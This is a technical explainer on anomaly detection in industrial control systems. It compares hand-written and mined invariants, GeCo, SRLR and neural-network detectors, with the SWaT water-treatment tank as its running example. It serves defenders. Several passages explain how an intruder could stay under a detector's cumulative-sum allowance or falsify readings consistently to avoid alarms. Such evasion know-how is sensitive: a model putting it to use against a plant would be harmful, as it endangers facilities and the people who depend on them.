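# Interpretable Rules and Black-Box Machine Learning for Detecting Anomalies in Industrial Control Systems

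## What is being detected, and what makes a detector interpretable or a black box?

An industrial control system (ICS) is the set of sensors, actuators, controllers and operator screens that runs a physical process, for example in a waterworks, power grid, refinery or factory. The sensors measure levels, flows, pressures and temperatures, often every second, and an on-site server stores the readings from each sensor and the states of each actuator as a time series called a process value. Anomaly detection means searching the process values for signs that something has gone wrong, from a worn pump to an intruder. Some detectors use rules or equations that an engineer can read. Others use trained models, usually neural networks, whose parameters people cannot interpret by inspecting them. Researchers disagree about which kind serves a plant better, and some of the disagreement is over terminology.

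### One tank in Singapore

Much of the research uses data from a single plant. Secure Water Treatment (SWaT) is a scaled-down waterworks in Singapore, and Raman, Ahmed and Mathur (2021), in *Machine learning for intrusion detection in industrial control systems*, put its output at five gallons of purified water a minute, in six stages. The plant begins with a storage tank, which Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues, in *GeCos Replacing Experts*, use as their worked example. Water comes in through a motorised valve, MV101. A pump, P101, sends it on to the next stage, and a second pump stands in reserve. Three meters report on the tank: LIT101 measures the level, FIT101 the inflow and FIT201 the outflow. (The letters give the kind of device and the first digit gives the stage it belongs to.)

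A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer, controls the tank. It reads the level from LIT101, opens valve MV101 when the level drops to a low mark, and closes it when the level reaches a high mark. An operator monitors the tank on a screen, the human-machine interface, and can override the PLC by hand. Supervisory software (SCADA, for supervisory control and data acquisition) links the screens to the PLCs of every stage. The level reading passes from the sensor to the PLC to the screen, and a fault or an intruder can change it anywhere along that route.

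The tank's process values also constrain one another, because the level can rise only if more water comes in than goes out. Detectors of every kind depend on relationships like this one. An engineer may specify the relationship as an invariant, a condition that should always hold in normal operation, or a neural network may learn it from recorded data.

### Alarm, shutdown, detector

Newcomers tend to run together three pieces of equipment that a plant keeps apart.

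A process alarm is a limit on one process value. If LIT101 exceeds its high limit, the operator sees a message on the screen and decides what to do. Plants seldom automate recovery because one alarm can have many causes, according to *Managing the unexpected* (2025), a study of control-room operators.

A safety system shuts the inflow or stops the machine when the process becomes dangerous, without waiting for the operator. It should have its own sensor and its own logic. "Safety" here means only physical safety, not security against intruders, as it does in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*.

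An anomaly detector compares many process values with a model of normal operation and raises an alarm when their combination no longer fits the model, even if each value is still within its limits. Umer and Jilani (2022), in *Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, describe the usual arrangement, in which the detector alerts plant engineers and the engineers decide how to respond. If the detector could close valves itself, false alarms could interrupt production.

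In December 2005, a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield oil depot in England after both its level gauge and its independent high-level switch failed. Staff used the gauge to follow the filling, and the switch should have shut the filling down, according to the COMAH Competent Authority's official report, *Buncefield*. Process Engineering's *Buncefield blast linked to faulty controls* recounts that petrol was entering Tank 912 at 550 cubic metres an hour when the level reading froze at around three in the morning. The tank should have been full by 5:20, and by then the gauge had missed nearly 1,300 cubic metres. The level alarms were useless too because they took their signal from the same gauge, as shown in a chart of the accident's causes by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The switch neither alerted the control room nor closed the pipeline valve,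 and pumping continued for 40 minutes after the tank began to overflow, according to Automation World's *UK Fire Probe Could Have Broad Impact*. A vapour cloud formed and exploded.

The gauge system also included a very simple form of anomaly detection. An operator could enter the movement intended for a tank, and the software would raise a discrepancy alarm if the level moved otherwise. The Joint Research Centre concluded that staff had not set this function up correctly for Tank 912 that night and had not been using it properly. They knew that the gauge's float tended to stick, and timed the filling with alarm clocks instead. Anyone on site could have understood an alarm showing that the tank was being filled but its level was not rising, and such an alarm might have exposed the stuck gauge two hours before the overflow. HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of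 overfill* records that the investigators' recommendation concerned the shutdown layer, where they called for a high-integrity system to prevent overfilling.

### What an anomaly can be, and what mistakes cost

Raman and colleagues trace anomalies to faulty components, temporary glitches, misconfiguration and cyberattacks, alone or together, but assume an attack in their own experiments. Operator error is another cause, as at Buncefield. It is often impossible to tell the cause from the process values. A flat line on LIT101 may come from a stuck sensor, a broken cable or an intruder replaying an old reading. In each case, a detector can at most show that the level no longer agrees with the flows.

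The shape of a disturbance matters to whoever has to respond. In *Between Zeros and Ones*, Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues (2026) sort disturbances into drift, spike, oscillation, repetition and switching. A spike from a slamming valve may call for an immediate shutdown, while a slowly drifting sensor may need only recalibration over some hours. Naming the shape is much harder than detecting that something is wrong. On SWaT data, a standard classifier scored about 85 out of 100 when it only had to separate attacks from normal operation, and about 38 when it had to name the behaviour. The score, macro F1, combines the share of cases found with the share of alarms that were right, averaged over the classes. The dataset has no behaviour labels, so these came from the researchers' own formulas, which makes the second score rough.

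A missed anomaly can let an industrial process do as much damage as it is capable of. Wolsing and colleagues cite an attack on a Texas water facility in which tanks overflowed for up to 45 minutes before detection. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* describes a more damaging 2026 attack on an Israeli food producer, in which an intruder switched refrigeration valves to manual and held them open. Liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and destroyed them, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system.

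A false alarm, raised when there is neither a fault nor an attack, wastes a technician's time, and after enough of them the technician becomes less attentive. *DAICS* (2020), which presents a neural-network detector, treats the trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks as a question of whether the system is usable at all, since an oversensitive detector gives the technician too many alarms to verify and a cautious one lets real attacks through. A detector that runs once a second makes 86,400 checks a day. If each check on a healthy plant had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of raising a false alarm, the control room would get about 86 a day.

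### When the screen itself is wrong

In 2026 intruders directly altered what operators saw of the process. The main public account is the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory issued with six other US agencies in April and updated in July. Since at least March, a group that the agencies believe to be affiliated with Iran had been disrupting PLCs at government facilities, water systems and energy companies. The intruders used the manufacturers' own programming software, running on rented servers, to connect to PLCs left exposed to the internet. They copied the project files, which hold the program a PLC runs, then altered or deleted parts of the logic and changed the data on operators' displays.

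The changes also disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so a system could become unsafe without alerting staff. At one victim's plant, the malicious file kept the ordinary operating logic, which would have made the plant look normal, but added instructions that overrode the ones keeping it within safe limits. A few of the attacks disrupted operations and caused financial loss.

Suppose the same thing happened at the SWaT tank. An intruder in the PLC opens MV101, stops P101 and holds the displayed level at a normal value. The high-level alarm no longer works, and neither does any shutdown that ran in the same PLC. But the data are inconsistent, because FIT101 measures water coming in and FIT201 measures none going out, while the displayed level stays constant. A detector that reads the flow meters can catch this if it also receives the displayed level, or if it gets the true LIT101 reading by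 a path the intruder does not control. If the intruder falsified every meter consistently on every path, neither a list of rules nor a neural network could find the attack in the process values, so the choice between them matters only for attacks that leave a trace there.

Attacks of this sort have continued. *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that an attack in late July targeted the operating technology of more than 30 water systems in Minnesota. In December, *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* (Geller, 2026) described a new campaign by CyberAv3ngers against water and energy companies in the United States and Britain. The group had compromised at least 75 devices in a campaign that began in 2023. The security company Palo Alto Networks found that the group had moved from defacing monitoring computers to sabotaging computers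 used for safety processes. This weakens the assumption that a shutdown system will always be available when a detector misses something.

### Two questions inside "rules versus machine learning"

An interpretable detector has decision logic that an engineer can read, check against the plant and correct. In a black-box detector, usually a neural network, nobody can read the decision logic from the parameters. A practical test is whether an engineer can trace an alarm to the condition that triggered it, decide whether that condition correctly describes the plant, and change it if it doesn't.

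An explanation is an account of one alarm, produced after the fact, and it may not match how the detector reached that alarm. Researchers at the University of Bristol built software to explain a machine-learning ICS detector, hoping to encourage operators to adopt such detectors, according to *Detecting/Explaining Industrial Hacks* in Communications of the ACM. The detector is still a black box, so an explanation can point to LIT101 when the network responded to something else, and the operator has no interpretable model to check it against.

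Who supplied a detector's model and whether people can read it are separate questions, but the usual contrast between rules and machine learning mixes them up. Raman and colleagues, for example, write that an anomaly detector made from plant data "is considered a black box", which judges its readability by its origin. Wolsing and colleagues start from a similar division between data-driven detectors, whose alarms are hard to understand, and expert-built ones, which operators can follow and correct. Their own detector, GeCo, fits neither side. It tries many simple formulas against recorded data and keeps the one that best predicts each process value. For LIT101, it found a one-line formula that predicts the next level from the present level and the two flows. This formula is a mined rule, meaning a readable rule or equation that no expert wrote.

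Experts can also build a model that is far too large for anyone to follow, though this case gets less attention. Chemical engineers write plant simulators as long systems of coupled equations, and a plant could run one alongside the real process and raise an alarm when the two diverge. Although each equation would be readable by itself, nobody could follow a particular alarm back through all of them.

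| | An engineer can read the model | An engineer cannot read the model |
|---|---|---|
| Experts supplied it | Invariants taken from the plant's design, such as "while MV101 is open and P101 is off, the level rises" | A full simulator of a chemical plant, with too many coupled equations to trace one alarm |
| An algorithm fitted it to plant data | GeCo, by Wolsing and colleagues: one short equation for each process value | *DAICS*: a neural network trained on recorded operation |

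The boundary between the columns is not sharp. A mined set of many thousands of rules would belong in the right-hand column even if each rule were short, and a technician may not understand a detector that a control engineer can read at a glance.

A model's origin and its readability are worth separating because they affect different things. Its origin determines whether the plant must supply expert time or data, and what kind of error to expect. Experts can repeat errors in the documents they rely on. Umer and Jilani describe a water tank whose vendor specification, copied into the PLC's control logic, gave an upper bound of 1,100 litres, while the recorded data put the real bound at 900. Experts can also run out of time. Wolsing and colleagues report that specialists from Singapore's Public Utilities Board worked for months on a model of SWaT without succeeding. A model fitted to data avoids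 both problems, but it treats whatever the plant did during the recording as normal. Readability determines whether anyone can find such an error before it causes trouble. An engineer can see from GeCo's equation for the tank that inflow raises the level and outflow lowers it by nearly equal amounts, as they should, but nobody can check this from the weights of a neural network.

### The test data

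Most comparisons of the two kinds rest on five public sources of data.

- SWaT: eleven days of recordings from the Singapore plant, the last four with staged attacks. Kampourakis and colleagues find that frozen readings are typical of its attacks.
- WADI (Water Distribution): a companion testbed in Singapore that models the pipes and tanks between a waterworks and its customers. Repeating patterns dominate its attacks.
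- HAI: a South Korean testbed that joins boiler, turbine and water-treatment equipment to a simulation of power generation. Its attacks lean towards sustained drift and oscillation.
- BATADAL (Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms): simulated readings from a town's water network, made for a research competition.
- Tennessee Eastman: a computer model of a chemical process that engineers at the Eastman company published in 1993. It comes with a set of preset process faults and no attacks.

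Because the attack styles differ, a detector tuned to SWaT may owe its score to being good at spotting frozen sensors. Tennessee Eastman results give some evidence of how well a detector finds failing equipment, but very little of how well it would find an intruder who is trying to stay hidden.

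## How do rule-based detectors work, and where do the rules come from?

A rule-based detector checks each new set of process values against a list of conditions and raises an alarm when one fails. Finding the right conditions is harder than checking them, and engineers have gradually passed more of the search to software. The methods range from an engineer typing in a number to a program trying more than a million formulas on recorded data and keeping those that fit best.

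### Limits on one process value

The simplest rule is the process alarm. Suppose an engineer sets the high limit for LIT101, the level in the SWaT tank, at 850 millimetres. Because readings jitter, a level hovering around 850 would trigger and clear the alarm many times a minute. A deadband or a delay prevents this. With a deadband, the alarm clears only at a lower value than the one that triggered it, say 840. With a delay, the alarm waits until the reading has stayed above the limit for a set time. *SRLR* (Zhou, Sourav et al., 2025) describes the standard PLC timer for this, whose output turns on only after its input has stayed true for longer than a preset time. The count restarts from zero whenever the input drops out. The level can keep rising during the delay. At half a millimetre a second, it rises five millimetres in ten seconds, which is harmless in a water tank but might not be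 in a reactor.

A rate-of-change alarm goes off when a reading changes faster than a set limit. With the inlet valve MV101 open and the pump P101 off, the level in the SWaT tank rises by roughly 30 millimetres a minute, so normal filling would not trigger an alarm set at 40. One of the staged SWaT attacks raised the LIT101 reading by a millimetre every second, or 60 a minute, which would trigger it. A false rise of 25 a minute would not, even with the inlet valve shut, because the rule does not include the valve's state.

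Both alarms also depend on the reported level being correct. *On the Generalizability and Transferability of Industrial Intrusion Detection Research* (Wolsing, 2026) describes an intruder who holds the reported level at a constant low value, so that the PLC keeps the inlet valve open and the tank overflows without a high-level alarm. To catch this, a detector has to compare the reported level with other information.

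### Invariants written from the plant design

An engineer can find rules for a detector in the plant's drawings. For example, FIT101 measures the flow behind valve MV101, so there should be a flow when the valve is open. This rule, called an invariant, is written "MV101 open ⇒ FIT101 > 0.1". It fails only when the valve is open and FIT101 reads 0.1 or less, so there is nothing to check while the valve is shut. The threshold is 0.1 rather than zero, which allows for a flow meter that reads slightly above zero in a dry pipe.

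Wolsing and colleagues collected the rules that experts had published for SWaT and ended up with a list of 33. These four show the range:

| Invariant | Why it should hold |
|---|---|
| MV101 open ⇒ FIT101 above 0.1 | Water flows through an open valve |
| LIT101 below 490 ⇒ MV101 open and FIT101 above 0.1 | The PLC refills a low tank |
| P101 on ⇒ MV201 open | The pump should not push against a closed valve |
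| LIT301 below 790, LIT101 above 810 and MV201 open ⇒ P101 on | The PLC pumps water onward when the next tank is low and this one is full |

Some of these rules describe the physics of the process, while others, the control rules, describe the PLC's program. Different attacks violate each kind. If an intruder falsifies the water level reading, the PLC still responds to it as programmed, so the attack can violate only a physical rule. Opening a valve at the wrong moment can violate only a control rule, because the water still behaves as physics predicts.

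The numbers in the rules are partly guesswork. Two rules in the list both require MV201 to be closed and P101 to be off when the third-stage tank is full, but one sets "full" at 1,010 millimetres and the other at 1,015. Each author had to guess how far a noisy reading might go past the PLC's switching point. Such guesses often fail. Wolsing and colleagues began with 63 published invariants, which specialists had written for a small, well-documented plant. They dropped 14 as duplicates and another 16, about a quarter of the original set, because they raised too many false alarms on the recorded data.

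The list also has gaps. None of the 33 rules connects the change in a tank's level with the flows in and out. If LIT101 froze at 650, it would violate no rule, because the rules about it apply only below 490 or above 810. This is close to the Buncefield failure. The rules also don't forbid inflow through a closed MV101 while the level is between 490 and 810.

Data can supply some of what the design drawings leave out, but it also introduces other errors. In 2017, Umer, Mathur and colleagues compared invariants derived from a water treatment plant's design with invariants derived from its data and concluded that neither source was adequate alone, according to the abstract in the CPS-VO research archive.

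### Invariants mined from logs

Feng, Palleti and colleagues (2019), in *A Systematic Framework to Generate Invariants for Anomaly Detection*, found rules by searching a log of normal operation instead of having an engineer write them. The log has one row of process values per second and must contain no anomalies. The search first generates candidate conditions, then looks for combinations of them that always occur together.

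The candidate conditions come from three sources. The first is the actuator states in the log, each of which gives one condition, such as "P101 on". The second is the change in sensor readings from one second to the next. Changes in a tank's level, for example, tend to cluster around a few values, such as one for filling, one for draining and one for standing still. The program fits a set of bell curves to these changes, using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra curves. "The level is changing at the filling rate" can then be a condition in a rule. The 33 hand-written invariants have no conditions of this kind.

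The last group of conditions comes from the moments when an actuator switched. PLCs usually switch a pump or valve when some reading reaches a critical value. The program therefore collects every second at which, for example, MV101 opened, and tries to predict each sensor's reading at those seconds from the other sensors' readings. The fitting method pushes the weights of irrelevant sensors to zero. If the prediction is within a small tolerance of the actual reading every time, the program has found a trigger, which may be a fixed number or a combination of sensor readings. It turns the trigger into two conditions, one for readings below it and one for readings above.

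A combination becomes a rule only if its right side was true whenever its left side was true in the log. To reduce coincidences, Feng and colleagues also set a minimum frequency. All of a rule's conditions must have been true together for more than a fraction θ of the log, and for more than a fraction γ of the time that its rarest condition was true. If the rarest condition is a pump running, which happened for 5% of the log, and γ is 0.9, the conditions must all have been true together for more than 4.5% of the log. The program also drops redundant rules. If "A ⇒ B" and "A ⇒ B and C" both always hold, it keeps only the longer one.

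The program tries a grid of values for γ and θ and keeps the pair that yields the most rules, provided that those rules seldom raise an alarm on two more days of normal data. On SWaT, where the plant's design had supplied 38 rules, 195 candidate conditions produced 5,805 rules when the limit was one false alarm in 10,000 seconds, and 17,737 when it was one in 1,000 seconds.

Mining rules from data also corrects the guessed margins. A design rule for the WADI testbed required valve 1_MV_004 to be off whenever the level 1_LT_001 was below 60, and it caused 55 false alarms in the test. The mined rule used a limit of 59.04 and caused none. About 65% of the rules mined for SWaT connect stages that aren't neighbours, while the design rules stay within one stage or connect it to the next.

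The same settings cause some of the drawbacks. The stricter SWaT run used a θ of 0.32, so each of its 5,805 rules describes a situation that filled more than 32% of the log. A pump that ran 5% of the time cannot appear as "on" in any of them. A reserve pump that stayed off throughout the recording causes a bigger problem, because "off" is its only recorded state and can end up on the right side of thousands of rules. The first time an operator legitimately starts that pump, those rules all fail together.

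A learned rule can hold throughout the training data by coincidence. One WADI rule is that if pump 1_P_002 is off, pumps 1_P_004 and 1_P_006 are off too. This rule exposed an attack that no design rule covered. But an engineer would have to find out whether the plant guarantees this relationship or the pumps just happened to be off together during the twelve days of training data, and then check thousands more rules. *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2025), a review of detection methods, suggests statistical model checking, which tests learned invariants against runs of the system and estimates how reliably they hold. This can eliminate rules that fail, but it can't explain why the remaining rules hold.

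Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a log covering only part of the plant's normal operation can lead to many false alarms, and Wolsing doubts that anyone can record every normal edge case. The search Feng and colleagues used also missed some switching points because it looks only for linear triggers. More flexible formulas would have found them but would also have produced more candidate conditions and more false alarms.

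### Recovering the controller's logic

Mined invariants describe everything that happened to be true in the log. Zhou and colleagues look only for the logic that the PLC runs. Reading the PLC's code would be simpler, but they report that several state-owned operators classify it as confidential and may not share it even with their security contractors. Some vendors also withhold core logic from the operators. But operators will usually allow a passive recording of the PLC's inputs and outputs.

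Their method, SRLR (symbolic regression based logic recovery), works from that recording. Symbolic regression searches for both the shape of a formula and its coefficients, whereas ordinary regression finds only the coefficients of a shape someone has already chosen. A neural network proposes formulas as strings of symbols, and the program scores each one by how closely it reproduces the PLC's output, then uses the scores to train the network to propose better ones. The finished detector doesn't use the network. It compares the PLC's commands with the output of the best-scoring formula.

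A formula can fit the data closely and still be hard to read. Zhou and colleagues tested the method on a smoothing filter common in PLCs, whose output is 0.8 times the current reading plus 0.16 times the previous one plus 0.032 times the one before that. Without a penalty for complexity, the search returned a nested fraction that scored 0.9966 out of 1 for fit. With the penalty, it scored slightly lower, at 0.9959, but returned weights of about 0.80, 0.17 and 0.03, which are close to the true ones and which an engineer would recognise.

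Three more changes suit the search to controllers:

- It discards the worst-fitting points, which are probably outliers.
- It can work on a transformed version of the equations, in which integration becomes division, so that controllers that use integrals get short formulas.
- It assumes that a controller stays in one operating mode for at least a few readings, which helps it separate the modes.

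In a simulated power grid, the frequency controller drops part of its formula when the error exceeds 0.1. SRLR approximately recovered both versions of the formula and estimated the threshold at 0.098.

On SWaT the search produced 15 rules that held throughout the training data. Most predict whether a pump or valve should be on, by checking whether a formula comes out at zero or above. The one for P205, a dosing pump in the second stage, is

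AIT202³ × FIT201 − AIT203 × FIT201′ + AIT203 − 2 × AIT203′ ≥ 0

where AIT202 and AIT203 are water-quality readings and the prime marks a slightly earlier one. The prediction matched the pump throughout the training data, and it exposed an attack that forced the pump off. But it's hard to see why dosing should depend on the cube of a water-quality reading, and the PLC's programmer almost certainly wrote something else. The hand-written invariants cover the same pump with a plainer condition, that dosing should stop once AIT203 passes 500. SRLR's formula is readable in the sense that an engineer can compute it by hand, but checking it against the plant is another matter.

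The method targets altered PLC logic, the kind of tampering that the FBI described in 2026, and Zhou and colleagues assume that the sensor readings are genuine. But some of the attacks in SWaT falsify those readings. Of the 36 attacks, 19 tampered with actuators and 6 with sensors that have a fixed relationship to an actuator. The other 11 changed sensor values in ways that the recovered formulas cannot detect. LIT301, for example, appears in the formula for valve MV302, but tampering with it does not change the prediction. For these 11 attacks, almost a third of the total, Zhou and colleagues fall back on an ordinary limit alarm based on the sensor's normal range in the training data, which for LIT301 is 780 to 1,020.

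Timing is another problem. SRLR found the relationship between MV101 and FIT101, but the recorded flow sometimes responds late, so the correct rule raises a false alarm. Smoothing the errors over time reduces this, much as a delay does for a limit alarm. Some controllers can't be described by a short formula at all, such as model predictive control, which solves an optimisation problem at every step.

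### An equation for every process value

GeCo, by Wolsing and colleagues, assigns an equation to every process value, sensors and actuators alike. It starts from the state-space form, a standard way to describe a process in control engineering:

$$x_t = A\,x_{t-1} + B\,u_{t-1}$$

Here $x$ is the state of the process, such as levels and temperatures, and $u$ is the set of inputs that act on it. The matrix $A$ describes how the state changes without inputs, and $B$ describes the effect of the inputs. GeCo simplifies $A$ so that each value in $x$ depends on its own past through a single factor. A factor of 1 suits a tank, whose level stays constant when nothing flows, and a factor below 1 suits a hot vessel that cools by itself.

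GeCo tries two function templates for each process value. One is a weighted sum of up to three other process values plus a constant. The other multiplies them and adds a constant. GeCo tries every combination of inputs, so nobody has to specify which values matter. SWaT has 48 usable process values, which allow 18,473 ways to choose up to three inputs. With two templates and one equation to find per process value, there are about 1.77 million candidates. GeCo fits each by least squares on the first 80% of the training data and, for each process value, keeps the one with the smallest average squared error.

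For the SWaT tank the winner was

next level = present level + 0.192 × inflow − 0.197 × outflow + 0.009

An engineer can check these coefficients against the tank's measured floor area. SWaT records flow in cubic metres an hour and level in millimetres, and an inflow of one cubic metre an hour raises the level in a tank with a floor of one square metre by 0.278 millimetres a second. A coefficient of 0.192 therefore implies a floor of about 1.45 square metres, and 0.197 implies about 1.41. These estimates for the same tank differ by less than 3%. The constant 0.009 has no physical meaning and probably absorbs noise. It does little harm because each prediction starts from the latest measured level, so the error doesn't build up.

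Experts can still improve the search by adding templates. Neither standard template describes how hot water warms a tank, because the effect depends on the share of new water in the mix. Wolsing and colleagues added a general template for mixing two fluids and ran GeCo on the HAI testbed, where it picked out the right flow, level and temperature readings by itself.

### From residual to alarm

GeCo compares each prediction with the next reading, and the difference is the residual. Feng and colleagues had avoided residuals because noise leaves no clean line between normal and abnormal ones, and because an intruder can stay just under whatever line the engineer draws. GeCo deals with part of this problem by adding residuals up over time, using the CUSUM (cumulative sum) method:

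$$C_t = \max\left(0,\; C_{t-1} + |x_t - \hat{x}_t| - \delta\right), \qquad C_0 = 0$$

The hat marks the predicted value, and $\delta$ is the allowance. Each second, the running total increases by the size of the residual and decreases by the allowance, but it never falls below zero. GeCo sets the allowance to the average residual in training plus one standard deviation. Ordinary noise is usually smaller than that, so the total keeps returning to zero, and only a run of large residuals makes it build up.

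The alarm threshold is the highest total reached in training, multiplied by a safety factor. Wolsing and colleagues used 1.42 for SWaT and 8.02 for HAI, so the factor depends heavily on the plant. Because the threshold is based on the maximum, one bad glitch in the training data can permanently make the detector less sensitive.

In this example, all figures except those in the tank equation are illustrative. With an inflow of 2.5 and no outflow, the equation predicts a rise of 0.192 × 2.5 + 0.009 = 0.489 millimetres a second. An intruder makes LIT101 report a rise of 1.0 millimetres a second, which leaves a residual of 0.511. The detector subtracts an allowance of 0.3 and adds the remaining 0.211 to a running total each second. The total is 5.908 after 28 seconds and 6.119 after 29, when it passes the threshold of 6 and triggers the alarm. By then the reported level is about 15 millimetres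 above the true one.

Without a cap, the total would keep growing and be near 127 after ten minutes. Once the attack ended, the alarm would stay on for almost seven more minutes, until the total fell below the threshold of 6. GeCo therefore caps the total at the threshold plus a fixed multiple of the allowance (5.98 times the allowance for SWaT). In this example the cap is about 7.8, and the alarm clears six seconds after the residuals return to zero.

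An intruder could also exploit the allowance. If LIT101 reported a rise of 0.7 instead of 1.0, the residual would be 0.211, less than the allowance, and the total would stay at zero. At the full 0.3 millimetres a second, the reading could drift 320 millimetres from the truth in about 18 minutes, which is the whole distance between the 490 and 810 marks in the design rules. In a real plant, noise uses up part of the allowance, so the intruder would have less room.

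### What the rules miss

A rule-based detector cannot catch violations of a relationship that is missing from its rules. In GeCo's model of SWaT, the reserve pump P102 has no link to any other process value. If an intruder falsified its status, no other equation could expose the false value, although the outflow meter would show the difference. People leave such gaps in hand-written rules because their time and attention are limited, while a program leaves them where the recorded data varied too little for it to learn the relationship, especially for equipment that rarely runs.

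Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues (2022) point out in *IPAL* that intruders can also push the process into a dangerous state by sending commands that the rules permit at the wrong moment. Suppose an intruder opens MV101 while the tank stands at 700 millimetres. Water flows in and the level rises as the tank equation predicts, so that equation never registers the attack. The design rules allow the valve to be open or closed between 490 and 810 millimetres, so they raise no alarm until the level passes 810. GeCo has a separate equation for the valve, which might register the change.

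Attacks that falsify several readings consistently are the hardest to detect. Wolsing and colleagues argue that most of GeCo's equations share process values, so an intruder would have to falsify nearly all of those values consistently to stay hidden. That holds for an attack that disturbs the whole plant, but a local attack may require far fewer false values. The first-stage PLC handles LIT101, FIT101 and MV101 together. When P101 is idle because the next tank is full, an intruder in that PLC could report a closed valve, no inflow and a steady level while water pours in. The true outflow is zero, which agrees with the false readings, so the tank equation and all 33 design rules still hold. Only a reading that reaches the detector by another route could expose the attack.

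## How do black-box detectors learn what is normal?

A neural-network detector works from residuals, as GeCo does, but it makes its predictions with one long formula containing tens of thousands of fitted numbers instead of GeCo's short equations. Its designers choose little more than the number and type of its layers.

### The recipe

Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, follow the usual procedure, and most published detectors vary only its details.

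1. Record the plant while it runs normally. The SWaT log has 51 process values a second for seven days. Deng and Hooi (2021), in *Graph Neural Network-Based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series*, drop the first six hours, because the plant takes five or six hours to settle after a start.
2. Rescale every process value to a common range, so that a level of 600 millimetres doesn't outweigh a flow of 2.5 cubic metres an hour.
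3. Hold back part of the log. Fung and colleagues train on 80% and keep 20%.
4. Give the network a window of past states, 50 readings long in their case, and adjust its weights until it predicts the next state of the whole plant well. Some designs reconstruct the window itself instead.
5. Run the finished network on live data and combine the errors on all process values into one score, usually the average squared error.
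6. Raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold taken from the held-back data. Fung and colleagues use the 99.95th percentile, so 99.95% of the held-back scores lie below it.

The held-back data matter because a network fits its training data more closely than later data, so a threshold based on the training errors would be too low. Even a threshold at the 99.95th percentile leaves one healthy second in 2,000 above it, or about 43 seconds a day. Kravchik and Shabtai (2019), in *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, reduce such false alarms by requiring the error to stay high for a set time. They choose the threshold and the time together to keep false alarms on the held-back data within a preset limit. Theory offers little help in choosing the threshold, and Inoue, Yamagata and colleagues (2017), in *Anomaly Detection for a Water Treatment System Using Unsupervised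 Machine Learning*, also had to find theirs by experiment.

This method needs no examples of attacks. That is a large part of its appeal, because recordings of attacks are rare and the next attack may not resemble them. But the recording of normal operation must be clean and complete, as it must be for mined rules.

### Three sensors, one score

Suppose a network predicts the level (LIT101), inflow (FIT101) and outflow (FIT201) of the SWaT tank a minute ahead, each on a scale from 0 to 1. It adds up the absolute errors and compares the total with a threshold of 0.08. All the figures are illustrative.

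| Situation | LIT101 error | FIT101 error | FIT201 error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy plant | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| An intruder shifts the LIT101 reading | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Pump P101 starts to clog | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The last two rows produce the same alarm, but one needs a security team and the other needs a mechanic. The operator can't tell which from a score of 0.10.

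The control room could display the three errors as well as the score, which would help in these two cases. It would not help if the intruder made FIT101 report zero while water poured in. Once FIT101's readings in the window are all false zeros, the network predicts zero inflow, which matches the reading. It also predicts a steady level, but the level is rising, so the large error falls on LIT101, even though that meter is correct. GeCo's tank equation would also put the alarm on LIT101, but an engineer can see that the equation uses two flow meters and would check those too. A neural network doesn't narrow the search in this way, because any prediction can depend on any input.

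Deng and Hooi tested a graph network on WADI, where one attack falsified a flow meter but kept its readings within their normal range. The network's largest error appeared at the valve that controls the flow, because the network had learned that the valve and meter readings rise together. Attribution methods, which score how much each input contributed to a model's output, are meant to find the true location of an attack.

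Adding up the errors can also hide a disturbance. If each of SWaT's 51 process values is off by 0.01 in normal operation, the total is already 0.51, and an error of 0.08 on one meter barely changes it. Squaring the errors gives more weight to large ones. *Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control Systems Using Sequence-to-Sequence Neural Networks* (Kim, Yun and Kim, 2019) uses the fourth power, which gives them even more. Deng and Hooi divide each error by its usual spread and keep only the largest. This identifies one process value but is less effective when a disturbance causes small errors in many values, as with the clogged pump, whose largest error is only 0.05.

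One SWaT attack set AIT504, a water-quality sensor, to 16, which made the reverse-osmosis stage shut down. In the network Fung and colleagues examined, the error on AIT504 was too small to raise an alarm. The total error passed the threshold more than 100 seconds later, after the rest of the plant had reacted. Kim and colleagues' network missed the attack. They note that AIT504 stays below 15 in normal operation, so a simple limit alarm would have caught the attack immediately.

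### What the different networks can represent

An autoencoder reproduces its input after compressing it through a narrow layer, which Kravchik and Shabtai made half the size of the input. This layer is too small to carry every process value independently, so training favours weights that exploit the connections between values. If MV101 is open and P101 is off, for example, the inflow and the rising level need little extra room. A combination that breaks these connections comes out distorted, and the distortion is the residual. An autoencoder that receives one instant at a time can detect only whether the values fit together at that instant. To detect whether they change normally over time, it needs a whole window of readings as one long list, and the network grows quickly as the window lengthens. On BATADAL, the simulated water network, Kravchik and Shabtai's autoencoder took up 67 kilobytes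 for single readings and about 21 megabytes for windows of 18.

A convolutional network slides small filters along the time axis. Because each filter uses the same weights at every position, it responds to a pattern such as the start of filling whenever that pattern occurs, and the network needs fewer weights. The network can't use anything that happened before its input window began.

A recurrent network reads the window one step at a time and carries an internal state forward. The common types, LSTM (long short-term memory) and GRU (gated recurrent unit), have gates that control how much of the state to keep, so in theory they can represent longer delays than a convolutional network. Kim and colleagues use one recurrent network to condense the first 90 seconds of a 100-second window and another to predict the last second from that summary and a few hints. In practice, the extra memory has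 not clearly helped. *Detecting Cyberattacks in Industrial Control Systems Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2018) found that convolutional networks beat more complex recurrent ones on SWaT while being much smaller and faster to train. Inoue and colleagues' LSTM took about two weeks to train.

A graph network adds a map of which sensors are related. Deng and Hooi's version gives each SWaT sensor a list of 64 numbers, which training adjusts until sensors that behave alike have similar lists. For each sensor, the network picks the 15 others with the most similar lists as its neighbours, then combines the recent readings of the sensor and its neighbours using weights that depend on those readings. An engineer can inspect this map, so the design is more open than the others. But the last layers combine the results for all sensors, so a prediction for LIT101 can also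 depend on sensors that are not its neighbours.

### Statistical detectors

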